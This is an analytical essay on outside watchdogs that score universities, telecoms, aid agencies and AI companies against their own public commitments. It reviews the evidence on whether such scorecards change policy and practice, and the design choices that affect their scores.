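# What makes watchdogs that score institutions against their own commitments effective

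## What commitment watchdogs do

A commitment watchdog is an outside organisation that publishes judgements of whether institutions keep their commitments, meaning public statements that they will or will not do something. For example, a university tells applicants that its students may speak freely, a supermarket chain says it will stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain year, or an AI company says it will test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. Often no law requires such statements. The watchdog collects them, compares them with whatever it can find out about the institutions' conduct, and publishes the result, usually as a grade, percentage or ranking.

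Regulators do something similar, but they can also fine a company, withdraw its licence or demand documents under threat of penalty, whereas a watchdog depends on other people caring about its verdict. An auditor has no such power either, but works inside the institution, with access to ledgers, logs and staff. A watchdog mostly reads what the institution has chosen to publish, along with press reports and any answers to its own questionnaires. Companies sometimes write this difference in access into their promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to be open with the public about their safety measures, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. They were to share more detail with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul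 Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. An outside watchdog therefore starts with less information about those companies than a government agency may have.

Other raters apply only their own standard. KLD Research & Analytics, an American firm, graded companies on their social and environmental performance. Its analysts did not need to know whether a company had made any commitments, so a company could score well after breaking one or badly without having made any.

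### The four families

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American non-profit that campaigns for free speech, rates the written speech rules of hundreds of US colleges as red, yellow or green.

Digital rights rankings compare technology and telephone companies on privacy and free expression. The best known comes from Ranking Digital Rights, which the writer Rebecca MacKinnon founded in 2013. It published its first index in November 2015, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies and that ran the project from January 2024. Ranking Digital Rights has since become independent, in April 2026 according to Altiorem's profile of the organisation, *Ranking Digital Rights*. Another non-profit, Superbloom Design, is now its fiscal sponsor, which roughly means it gives the project a legal and financial structure.

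Corporate pledge trackers follow promises that have a target date. Many organisations run them. For example, the charity Compassion in World Farming tracks food companies' promises on caged hens, and a group of research institutes that includes Oxford Net Zero tracks climate targets.

The newest group of watchdogs scores AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades the companies. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched a smaller scorecard, AI Lab Watch, in 2024.

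A watchdog may measure an institution against the institution's own promise, a pledge that many institutions share, a law, or the watchdog's own standard. Few watchdogs use only one of these yardsticks. FIRE's *Spotlight on Speech Codes 2025* (2025) explains that the First Amendment to the US Constitution binds public universities whether or not they have promised free speech, while most private universities have made that promise themselves. A college that clearly and consistently places other values above free speech gets a "Warning" label instead of a colour, which makes sense if the complaint against the others is partly that they do not live up to what they tell students. Ranking Digital Rights, which is closer to KLD, takes its indicators (the single questions in a scorecard that a researcher can answer from evidence) from international human rights standards, then checks what each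 company has disclosed and committed itself to. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman listed the companies' commitments on a page that had no connection with the scores.

How an institution can respond to a bad score depends partly on whose standard the watchdog used. A company can dispute somebody else's standard more easily than its own commitments, though it can always withdraw those commitments.

### Safety frameworks

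Much of what the AI scorecards examine comes from the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold.

In a typical framework, the company picks a danger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold, perhaps the point at which the model would give real help to a person with no training in biology. It then tests its models, during training and before release, to see how close they come. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must add protections, such as filters that block certain answers and tighter security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If those protections are not enough, the company holds the model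 back. Under the Seoul text, signatories agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case. They also accept that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. A watchdog needs that second condition because no one can check whether a company has kept a promise to stop at a threshold that was never defined.

People disagree about how dangerous AI is, but AI Lab Watch argued that companies can still make good commitments by stating what they will do if particular warning signs appear. A company that doubts the danger gives up little by agreeing to act if the danger appears.

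These documents stem from two rounds of voluntary pledges. In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments to the White House that included testing their models before release. The 16 companies at Seoul went further, promising to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

### Policy, practice and outcome

An institution's response to a watchdog can change its written policy, its practice, and the outcome for the people affected, but a change in one may not bring a change in the others. Suppose a mobile operator, Tarn Telecom, announces that it will publish a yearly report on government demands for user data. Police forces and security agencies have already been asking Tarn for call records and customers' locations, and outsiders have not known how often.

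Tarn's written policy changes on the day it adds the promise to its website. The first report, published the following spring, is also a written change, because the term covers what an institution discloses as well as the wording of its rules. A researcher can check both from a desk by confirming that the promise exists and that there is a report for the right year covering every country where Tarn has customers.

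Practice is how Tarn's legal staff handle a police officer's request for records. They may check for a legal basis, ask the officer to narrow the request, or refuse it. They may also send the records within the hour, as they always have. Tarn can publish its report on time without changing how the staff handle requests. It can also leave telephone requests out of its count, and a watchdog that sees only the report has almost no way of noticing.

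The outcome is the effect on Tarn's customers. A journalist's sources might stay secret when they would otherwise have been found out, or the state might put fewer people under surveillance it has no right to conduct. Better practice at Tarn makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If the security service taps the network directly, or buys the same location data from an advertising broker, the journalist is no safer even if Tarn's lawyers turn down every improper request.

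Organisation scholars call such gaps decoupling. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that their field has paid too much attention to the gap between policy and practice and has missed a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends, in which an organisation follows its policy but the policy does not serve its purpose. They expect such organisations to become more complex internally, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals. Tarn, for example, might hire three people to compile the report and nobody to contest the requests. There is also an opposite gap, which a scorecard built on documents will miss. A company may treat requests carefully but promise nothing, because a promise raises expectations and makes the practice harder to stop.

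According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Impact*, the South African telephone company MTN published its first transparency report in time for the group's 2020 index and cited the group as a key source of the reporting standards it followed. This is good evidence that MTN changed what it puts in writing, but it doesn't show how MTN's staff handle requests. *Our Theory of Change* describes the index data as a starting point for other researchers, who can test whether companies follow their own policies.

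People disagree about how much a written change is worth without such testing. In *When Does Transparency Improve Performance?*, Honig, Lall and Parks (2019) used evidence from 23,000 aid projects in 148 countries to examine policies that give people a formal right to request information from public institutions. They argue that these policies improve an institution's performance only where enforcement stops officials from avoiding compliance. They studied public aid bodies, and private companies might behave differently, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a new paragraph in a policy has changed what an institution does.

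The outcome level is even harder to assess for safety frameworks. These frameworks are meant to prevent disasters, and most people would expect a year without one whether a company was careful or just lucky. Watchdogs in this field can realistically hope to see a framework's text and, with effort, some of the company's practice.

### How a score could move an institution

A published score has no effect until somebody reacts to it. That could be the institution's peers, customers, investors, or staff, or people who can take the institution to court.

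Embarrassment before peers is one of the better-supported ways that watchdogs influence institutions. Publish What You Fund, a British non-profit, grades aid agencies on how openly they publish what they spend. It had fewer than ten staff and a 2017 budget of about £600,000, so it had little power to threaten them. *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?* (Weaver 2018) summarises an evaluation by Weaver and Dan Honig, which used statistical analysis and interviews with 465 people in the aid world across seven countries. Senior officials who responded to the index did so mainly because they worried about their standing among other aid agencies, and much less because they expected any material reward. Agencies whose main business was aid, such as USAID, responded far more readily than the US Department of Defense, for which aid was a sideline. Weaver wrote the summary as a guest post for Publish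 What You Fund's own site, and its tone is congratulatory, but this difference is what one would expect if concern for peer standing drove the responses, since defence officials care less about what aid officials think of them.

Governments react to scores too. Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), studied the annual report in which the United States grades other countries on their efforts against human trafficking. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report included them, and so were countries on its "watch list". Kelley and Simmons suggest this is partly because the minister responsible for the policy has a personal interest in fixing it before the next round of grades. The result may not carry over to a small non-profit, because they stress that a rating's force depends on the status of whoever issues it, and here the rater was the United States.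 The result also covers only changes in written law.

Customers and investors can respond to a poor score by taking their money elsewhere, and a company may act early to prevent this. Chatterji and Toffel (2007), in *Shamed and Able*, studied more than 650 American firms after a large rating agency expanded its coverage to companies that had not asked to be rated. Firms with poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others did, and those that could improve at low cost improved the most. This suggests that a watchdog will probably have more success asking a company for a yearly report than asking it to delay a profitable product.

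Good grades may weaken later performance. Kelley and Simmons suggest that a favourable rating can make its holder work to keep it. But *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of KLD's ratings in the early 1990s, which found that firms let their performance slip after KLD rated them favourably. If that holds for watchdogs as well, a scorecard could push the worst institutions to improve while the best ones relax.

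Support for staff who already want the change is less visible from outside. Suppose a compliance officer at Tarn has spent two years asking for money to produce a transparency report. She can now show the board the company's low score printed beside a competitor's high one. Weaver's evaluation offers only partial evidence of this kind of support. The aid index worked through senior officials who could champion transparency inside their agencies, but the reformers it supplied with information and clear standards were mainly people with some power over the agencies, such as the legislative committees that approve their budgets. Ranking Digital Rights has more direct evidence from the summer of 2018, when an independent evaluator interviewed 12 company representatives on its behalf. Eight confirmed that their companies had made changes to fit its indicators better. Employees who agree to such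 an interview are probably friendlier to the index than their colleagues, so the proportion may not hold for companies in general, but the interviews do suggest that people inside the firms were using the index.

Legal exposure works differently because the promise becomes evidence. A court may treat a university's assurances to its students as part of a contract, and consumer law in many countries forbids companies to deceive their customers. A watchdog's archive can help a plaintiff or regulator show what an institution promised and when. Legal threats can't always be separated from other pressures. When more than a dozen American colleges cut back or abolished their systems for reporting "biased" speech, FIRE listed lawsuits among the possible causes, along with scrutiny from elected officials and pressure from students, alumni, trustees and groups like itself, and concluded that there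 was no single reason.

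## Deciding what counts as an effect and measuring it

A watchdog's effect is the difference between what institutions did and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so every claim of impact depends on an estimate. Researchers use the term attribution for showing that a watchdog caused a change. Outsiders have good reason to check the estimate, since a watchdog that uses its record to raise money will be tempted to overstate its effect.

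A watchdog can have an effect even when the institutions it scores don't visibly change. Suppose universities across a country tighten their speech rules, but the ones on a watchdog's list don't. The list may have prevented a lot of harm, but a count of improved policies would be zero.

### Before the first score

To measure its effect, a watchdog needs a baseline consisting of a dated copy of every policy it intends to score, scored on the same questions it will use in later years. It should collect the baseline before it announces the project. A company that hears in March about a scorecard due in September may rewrite its policies in June, and a baseline from September would miss the change the watchdog caused.

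Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, faced this difficulty in studying Doing Business, a World Bank report that compared the time and money a firm needed to comply with each country's regulations. The Bank put its first data online in 2002, issued a report on 145 countries in 2004, added lists of the best and worst performers in 2005 and did not rank every country until 2006. Governments could have started to respond at any of these points. The researchers had to recover some early figures from an internet archive, and they concede that the ranking's arrival does not sharply separate the periods before and after it.

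The watchdog should also write down in advance which changes it expects, from which institutions and by when. Otherwise it can count whichever scores happen to rise as its successes. The 2020 Aid Transparency Index covered 47 donors on 35 indicators (Weaver 2020, *The promise – and pitfalls – of the Aid Transparency Index*), which makes 1,645 separate scores, and some of them would rise in any year. Researchers guard against picking out successes afterwards by preregistering a study, which means lodging their predictions with a registry before they collect the data. A watchdog could get much of the same benefit by posting its predictions on a dated page on its website. The predictions are more useful if they also name indicators that should stay the same. If a watchdog campaigns for three changes and thirty other indicators rise just as fast, the campaign probably had little to do with the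 three changes.

Predictions about scores are safer than predictions about ranks. In 2017 China's Doing Business score improved, but the country fell seven places in the draft ranking because countries close to it had improved more. The source is Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, a law firm's report to the World Bank's board.

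### Other reasons why scores rise

Suppose Tarn Telecom publishes its first report on government demands for user data a year after a watchdog marks it down for having none. A new law may have required the report. Researchers can usually tell from the law's date and wording, or from what Tarn's subsidiaries do in countries the law doesn't cover.

A scandal is harder to rule out because it can prompt the company and the watchdog to act at the same time. If newspapers reveal that Tarn handed over a reporter's call records, Tarn's board may order a report and the watchdog may add an indicator on the subject, both in response to the story. The timing will then make the indicator and the report look linked even if they are not.

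A whole group of institutions can also change for reasons unrelated to the scoring. Doshi and colleagues report that only 13% of the countries in the Doing Business ranking required fewer than six procedures to start a business in 2002, and half did by 2014. But the ranking began when many economists and governments already favoured deregulation, and some of those countries would have cut procedures without it.

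Sometimes scores change because the scorecard has changed, not the institutions. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, reports that Doing Business grew from 5 indicators and 133 countries to 12 indicators and 190 countries. If a watchdog adds institutions that are better than the old ones, its average rises even if no institution has improved. It can avoid this by reporting the change only for institutions that appear in both editions. When the scoring method changes, staff need to re-mark the old documents under the new rules. The Bank did this for its data from 2003 onwards, but people still argued about the revisions. Its chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated the ranking to undermine Chile's socialist government, and then retracted the claim. In *Chart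 of the Week #3*, Sandefur and Wadhwa thought that Romer's theory was probably not credible, and that the Doing Business numbers weren't credible either.

Regression to the mean is the easiest rival explanation to overlook. Every score contains some luck. A researcher may miss a policy buried on a subsidiary's website, or a factory may have an accident in the year of the rating. Some institutions at the bottom of a first ranking are there through bad luck, and their scores will tend to rise next time even if the ranking has no effect. A watchdog that boasts about how much its worst performers improved is therefore choosing the group most likely to rise by chance. It can reduce the problem by scoring every institution twice before publication and averaging the two results.

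### Which evidence to trust

Before-and-after counts are the weakest evidence, because all of these rival explanations fit them equally well. The World Bank counted 3,057 sets of reforms from 2006 onwards in the areas Doing Business covered. That count shows that governments made many reforms, but it provides very little evidence of why they made them.

A change is easier to attribute to a score when it comes soon after the score and matches it in detail. In February 2008 Albania's government asked the World Bank's Doing Business reform unit to review a draft law on protecting investors, and Albania enacted the law a month later. The request is stronger evidence of a link between the ranking and the law than the dates alone. But Albania already had a draft and might have passed it without the Bank.

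An institution's statements can give its own account of why it acted, which a timeline cannot. Doshi and colleagues collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the ranking. In one, Indonesia's planning minister said that the ministry had written a regulation in response to the Bank's survey. This is stronger evidence than general praise for an index because it names a particular rule. But a leader who already wants to deregulate can use an outside ranking to overcome opponents at home, and will then exaggerate its importance. Companies may be tempted to understate a watchdog's influence, since few executives like to say that a campaign group changed their minds.

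Interviews by an outside evaluator are better still. The evaluator can ask what else was happening at the time, compare the accounts of people with different interests, and promise anonymity. Politeness and poor memory can still distort the answers, and people who agree to talk may differ from those who refuse. This selection problem also limits the interviews with company staff about Ranking Digital Rights.

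None of this shows what would have happened without the watchdog. To estimate that, a researcher needs similar institutions that the watchdog did not publicly score. Suppose a watchdog publishes scores for 20 telephone companies and privately scores another 20 without telling them. Two years later, it scores all 40 again.

| Average score out of 100 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with published scores | 40 | 52 | +12 |
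| Companies without published scores | 36 | 45 | +9 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | +3 |

The companies the watchdog rated gained 12 points, while those it did not rate gained 9, presumably because of new laws, scandals and broader changes in the industry. The watchdog could truthfully announce the 12-point gain, but the best estimate of its own effect is 3 points.

The subtraction assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the watchdog. Watchdogs often score the largest companies first, and those companies may already have been improving faster, which would make the effect look too large. Scores from several earlier years would show whether they were. The comparison can also understate the effect, because unrated companies may copy rated ones. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) used KLD's environmental ratings to test whether a firm's pollution depended on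 the share of its peers that KLD rated, as well as on the firm's own rating. In the example, if 2 of the unrated companies' 9 points came from copying rated competitors, the background trend was 7 points and the effect on the rated companies was 5.

Random assignment provides the strongest evidence of an effect. If a lottery decides which institutions the watchdog scores, and there are enough of them, the scored and unscored groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Few watchdogs would agree to leave out a notorious offender because of a coin toss, but one that can add only 30 institutions a year could draw the order by lot and compare those it has scored with those still waiting. This requires a fairly large number of institutions, and there are too few frontier AI companies for their scorecards to make much use of it.

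### Polluters with poor ratings

*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) comes closer to a proper comparison than most research in this area. The firms it studied had not asked KLD to rate them, which matters because a firm that volunteers for a rating has probably improved already or plans to. Improvement after poor ratings came mainly from firms that could improve cheaply and from firms in heavily regulated industries.

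Regression to the mean could produce part of this pattern, since a firm with an unusually dirty year is likely to get a poor rating and then look cleaner the next time. But there is no obvious reason that effect would be larger for firms that can cut pollution cheaply, so the pattern is some evidence that firms responded to the ratings. The result for regulated industries is more ambiguous. Firms there may gain more from a good reputation, because officials inspect them often and can make it harder for them to operate. But they are also the firms most likely to face a new pollution rule in the same years, which could explain the result instead.

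KLD's ratings were only a rough guide to conduct. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel checked them against pollution records and found that KLD's "concerns", its marks against a company, summarised past performance fairly well. Firms with more concerns also polluted slightly more and broke more environmental rules in later years. This is compatible with Chatterji and Toffel's result, because a firm can improve faster than its rivals and still be dirtier. KLD's "strengths", its marks in a company's favour, did not accurately predict pollution or violations, so researchers could not treat a rise in strengths as proof of better conduct.

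### Aid agencies and professional pride

*A Race to the Top?* (Honig and Weaver, 2019) is the full version of the aid index evaluation, in which officials' standing among their peers mattered more than money. Honig and Weaver followed donors' transparency from 2006 to 2013 and compared each donor's record before and after the index began to cover that donor. Because donors entered the index at different times, a change that affected the whole aid sector in one year is unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of the index. They then used interviews to find out why some agencies had responded.

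The interviews added an account of how officials came to care. Agency staff learned from the index what publishing data well involved, and they compared experiences with colleagues elsewhere who were trying to do the same. Weaver attributes the index's authority partly to its independence and partly to Publish What You Fund's work with donors and outside reviewers to check each year's ratings. This contact makes the index's effect harder to measure, because an agency in regular touch with its rater may learn to present its existing data better as well as to publish more.

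Honig and Weaver stress that donors responded very differently. An average effect would conceal that some agencies changed a great deal and others hardly at all. Publish What You Fund also chose which donors to include, and it may have chosen those it expected to influence. The study measured disclosure, but in her 2020 essay Weaver describes the real promise of transparency as better and more accountable aid, which an agency's score cannot establish.

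### Warning letters to legislators

The nearest thing to a randomised trial of a watchdog is Nyhan and Reifler's *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (2014), which studied legislators in nine American states where PolitiFact, an organisation that rates the truth of politicians' statements, had a local affiliate. Nyhan and Reifler randomly divided 1,169 state legislators into three groups. Before the November 2012 election, they sent one group three letters that mentioned the local fact-checkers, described what a bad rating could do to a career and included two examples of PolitiFact's worst verdict, "pants on fire". A second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the third group received no letters.

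The researchers then counted legislators who got a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse, or whose claims somebody questioned in the press. This happened to 22 (2.8%) of the legislators who had not received warning letters and 5 (1.3%) of those who had. The warned legislators got about as much press coverage as the others, so the letters do not seem to have simply made them quieter.

That is a large relative drop, but it depends on 27 people. Only a third of the legislators received the warning, so one would expect about 11 of them to be caught if it had no effect. Three more cases among them would have halved the difference. The main analysis used a one-sided test, which can detect only a change in the expected direction, and put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at 2.8%. A two-sided test would roughly double this to 5.6%, just over the conventional 5% limit.

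Nyhan and Reifler also measured criticism, which is an imperfect stand-in for dishonesty. They accept that legislators may have made fewer specific claims, leaving less to check. PolitiFact was already working in all nine states, so they tested the effect of reminding legislators about a fact-checker, not of introducing one. This is still useful to a watchdog, since a letter saying what it will check and when it will publish costs almost nothing. The letters that mentioned only a study made no significant difference, which suggests that the threat of bad publicity caused the effect, although with so few cases the study could easily have missed a moderate effect from them.

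### Doing Business and the people who kept the score

The World Bank wanted its ranking to change policy. Staff wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." Doshi and colleagues tested whether governments responded, using four measures of how hard it is to start a business: the number of procedures, the days they take, their cost and the minimum capital a founder must put up.

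They compared these measures before and after the full ranking of 2006 in 134 countries, allowing for each country's previous level and its economic circumstances. All four fell, with costs about 11% lower than otherwise expected, minimum capital about 10% lower, days about 8% and procedures 3% to 4%. They then added a steady yearly trend to separate the ranking's effect from general improvement. The estimated effect shrank to about 5% for cost and about 2% for procedures, and both were significant only by a lenient statistical test. The effects on days and minimum capital were no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers call the effects modest. They could not compare ranked countries with unranked ones, because the ranking covered every country from the same year.

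Doshi and colleagues found stronger signs of a response inside governments. By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the Doing Business data to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made 2.7 reforms a year, against 1.2 elsewhere, and rose 11 places on average while the others fell 13. Countries with a committee also gained about one place for each reform, nearly twice as much as countries without one. No one knows exactly when most of the committees started, so governments already keen on reform may have set them up. The extra places per reform suggest that officials were choosing reforms for their effect on the ranking. Doshi and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test and take no position on whether the reforms were good.

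The World Bank's Doing Business report measured business rules as written. One comparison of those measures with the Bank's own surveys of firms found that countries' ranks were largely unrelated to what businesses experienced. For example, some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones.

To test whether the ranking influenced investors, the researchers described an unnamed emerging economy to 150 American investment professionals. Some learned that it ranked 30th on Doing Business, some that it ranked 130th, and some saw no rank. On a seven-point scale of willingness to recommend investing, the country scored about 1.1 points lower when ranked 130th than when ranked 30th, and about one point lower than when it had no rank. A rank of 30 brought no clear advantage over having none. Adjusting for the investors' backgrounds reduced the gap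 between a rank of 130 and no rank to about 0.6 points and made it much less certain. The investors were also judging a hypothetical country on only four economic facts, so a ranking would probably matter less in their ordinary work.

Later events showed that the Bank's own staff could alter the scores, a danger none of these tests covered. The World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) disclosed reports of irregular changes to the data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees and reviewed 80,000 documents.

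Machen and colleagues describe how China's rank changed. In October 2017 the staff approved the 2018 edition for printing with China in 85th place, down from 78th. The Bank was then asking its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their ranking. Aides to the Bank's president asked the team to see what would happen if they added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted the country to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Another idea was to use the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of an average, but the same change would also have helped other countries. A few team leaders then looked for figures they could defend changing. They altered three, in the sections on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and China returned to 78th.

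The lawyers found that staff altered Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition so that it would replace Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. A Bank employee had already gone to Jordan to look for errors in its figures and had found none. The Bank also sold advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, and some of these projects concerned the conditions that Doing Business measured. AP (2021) reported in *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* that Georgieva disagreed with the investigators' findings. The World Bank (2021) discontinued Doing Business on 16 September, the day after the lawyers submitted their report.

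The trends that Doshi and colleagues charted end in 2014, before the altered editions, so the affair does not overturn their results. It does show how a rater can create an apparent effect, or hide one, by changing a few entries. Anyone who used the published ranking to study China would have seen its position hold steady. Watchdogs have less to offer governments than the World Bank does, but many take donations, and some advise the institutions they score. Publishing the evidence behind every score and a log explaining each correction would make such changes much easier to catch.

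### When institutions respond

The findings fairly consistently show that institutions respond more when raising their score is easy. The firms Chatterji and Toffel studied improved most where improvement was cheap, and governments could often gain places in Doing Business by amending a rule. Such responses are also less informative, because the easiest way to raise a score may be a change that affects nobody. It also seems to help when someone has the job of responding, as with the reform committees and the aid officials who took professional pride in transparency.

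The researchers disagree more about whom the institutions are trying to please. Honig and Weaver found that aid officials thought about their peers and worried little about money. Doshi and colleagues found politicians who talked openly about attracting investors, and investors who judged a badly ranked country less favorably. Both may be right, since finance ministers, unlike aid agencies, depend on investors. A watchdog could ask which audience its targets worry about before deciding where to send its results.

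The studies also disagree about which institutions respond. Chatterji and Toffel found that mainly firms with poor ratings did. Sharkey and Bromley tracked the toxic emissions of firms that KLD added to its ratings between 2001 and 2004. They found that being rated prompted a response regardless of the rating, according to *One Way to Tame Polluters*, a summary of their work by the business school Chicago Booth. The study described by the CLS Blue Sky Blog found instead that firms slackened after good ratings, but it covered the early 1990s, when few companies had received such a rating, and the difference in period may explain some of the conflict. Until someone resolves it, a watchdog should keep checking its highest-rated institutions as closely as its lowest-rated ones.

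## Choosing promises and turning them into scores

Institutions tend to change whatever raises their score with the least effort, so a watchdog's choice of promises largely determines what it can get them to change. It first has to leave out promises nobody could check. For example, no evidence could show that Tarn Telecom had broken the promise "We take our customers' privacy seriously."

### What makes a promise checkable

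A checkable promise names an act, a date and the party responsible, and keeping it leaves evidence that outsiders can see. The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework by the next summit comes close to this ideal. A company either publishes a document or doesn't, the summit was the deadline, each signatory had to produce its own framework, and anyone can check the pledge by looking for the published framework.

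The commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are much harder to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on them. Every company made essentially the same eight commitments, although some mostly don't build models and so have few model weights to guard. Only one commitment, on public reporting, required the companies to publish evidence that they had kept it.

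The White House also limited which models the promises covered. In July 2023 they applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released, so a company that never built one had promised very little. When more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A watchdog has to decide which models count before it scores any company. Wang and colleagues judged each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024.

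One of the vaguest phrases in the text commits the companies "generally" to protecting children. That could mean keeping young children away from a chatbot or stopping adults from using an image generator to make sexual images of children, two tasks that require very different work. Wang and colleagues turned the phrase into a single yes-or-no indicator, looking for partnerships with child-protection organisations such as Thorn, and for services or tools that make it harder to exploit children with AI. Adobe earned the point for blocking known abuse images, and Anthropic for reporting such material to a national clearing house. The researchers had decided to credit constructive steps and overlook contradictory ones, so Meta earned the point for its partnerships even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

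This indicator is easy to answer, but a company could pass it and leave children no safer. A stricter watchdog might ask whether the company tests its image model for this kind of abuse before release and whether it publishes the results. Those are better questions, but the company could fairly reply that it had promised to do neither. The more precise the indicators a watchdog draws from a vague pledge, the more it applies its own standard.

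The pledge on bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws, is far more specific. The companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who find weaknesses in their AI systems, or to add those systems to an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues turned each option into an indicator, one for whether the company has set up a bounty for its AI and one for whether it has extended an existing programme to cover AI.

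Scoring the two halves of the pledge separately understated compliance, because the White House had joined them with "or", so a company could keep the promise by doing either. Google scored one out of two for extending its existing programme to attacks on generative AI. Inflection, which had no older programme to extend, scored the same for setting up a pilot bounty. The average on this commitment was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. The other eight had done at least one of the two things, so half of the companies had kept the pledge as worded.

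### The reward for silence

Scoring institutions only on what they have promised creates a problem even when every promise is perfectly checkable. Suppose Tarn Telecom has made ten promises about its users' data and kept seven. Its rival Fell Mobile has made two promises and follows only those two practices. Beck Networks has promised nothing but follows four of the ten practices that Tarn promised.

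| Yardstick | Tarn | Fell | Beck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own promises | 7 of 10 (70%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | No score |
| A ten-point pledge that Tarn and Fell have signed | 7 of 10 (70%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | No score |
| The watchdog's own ten-point standard | 7 of 10 (70%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Fell ranks first on the first measure, and Beck is not scored at all. Tarn could reach 100% most quickly by deleting the three promises it has broken, but its customers would then have fewer assurances. This kind of scoring also discourages companies from making precise promises, since a company that lists ten separate duties can fail on any of them.

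Scoring companies on a pledge they have all signed removes Fell's advantage, because each company then has the same number of promises to keep. But a shared pledge contains only what all the signatories would accept, and Beck can avoid being scored by refusing to sign. The pledge may also fit some signatories badly, as the one on model weights did.

An absolute standard applies to every company, whatever it has promised, and is the only one of the three that covers Beck. Companies can dispute it more easily because they never agreed to it. It also treats a broken promise the same as a promise never made. Tarn loses three points for failing to follow practices it had promised its customers, and Beck loses six for failing to follow practices it never mentioned, but a customer who chose Tarn because of its promises has a complaint that Beck's customers don't.

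The watchdog could instead score companies on their own promises and give Beck a separate label, much as FIRE gives a "Warning" to colleges that openly put other values above free speech. This works only if readers think the label is at least as bad as a low grade. It also lets Fell keep making two easy promises.

The simplest repair is probably to publish both how many of the ten practices each company has promised and how many of those promises it has kept. Tarn would get 10 and 7, Fell 2 and 2, and Beck 0 and 0. Deleting a promise would then lower Tarn's first number. The drawback is that a pair of numbers doesn't by itself rank the companies.

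### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

The White House study is a shared-pledge scorecard. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Seven companies signed originally, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for every score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

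The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The companies earned about half of the available points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The actual agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements largely to ambiguous wording, which suggests that turning a pledge into questions, even carefully, does not remove its vagueness.

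They counted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They read each company's main documents, used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more on every indicator, and checked the links it returned. They argue that relying on companies' own publications is fair because each company controls its score by deciding what to publish. It also means that the score measures what companies document rather than how they act.

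OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The final paper gives the average as 53.3%, but the 16 company scores printed in it average 52.5%.

Some choices in the rubric affected these results. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, while the other companies averaged 40.7%. Part of this gap arose because membership alone earned two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a body that shares information on risks. Together these points were worth nearly 7 percentage points, though a few of the other companies earned them by other means.

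Companies whose models produced neither images nor audio also automatically got full marks on four indicators about marking or tracing such AI-made content. In the company-by-company results that Wang and colleagues published, Inflection and Adobe each scored 11 out of 30. Adobe had built tools for labelling images and audio, whereas Inflection got four of its points automatically. Without those four indicators, Inflection's score would be 7 out of 26, or 27%, compared with Adobe's 37%.

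Giving each indicator the same weight makes commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting supplies seven of the 30 points and bug bounties only two, because the White House wrote more about reporting. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, Microsoft would overtake Google for third place, by 73.5% to 72.2%.

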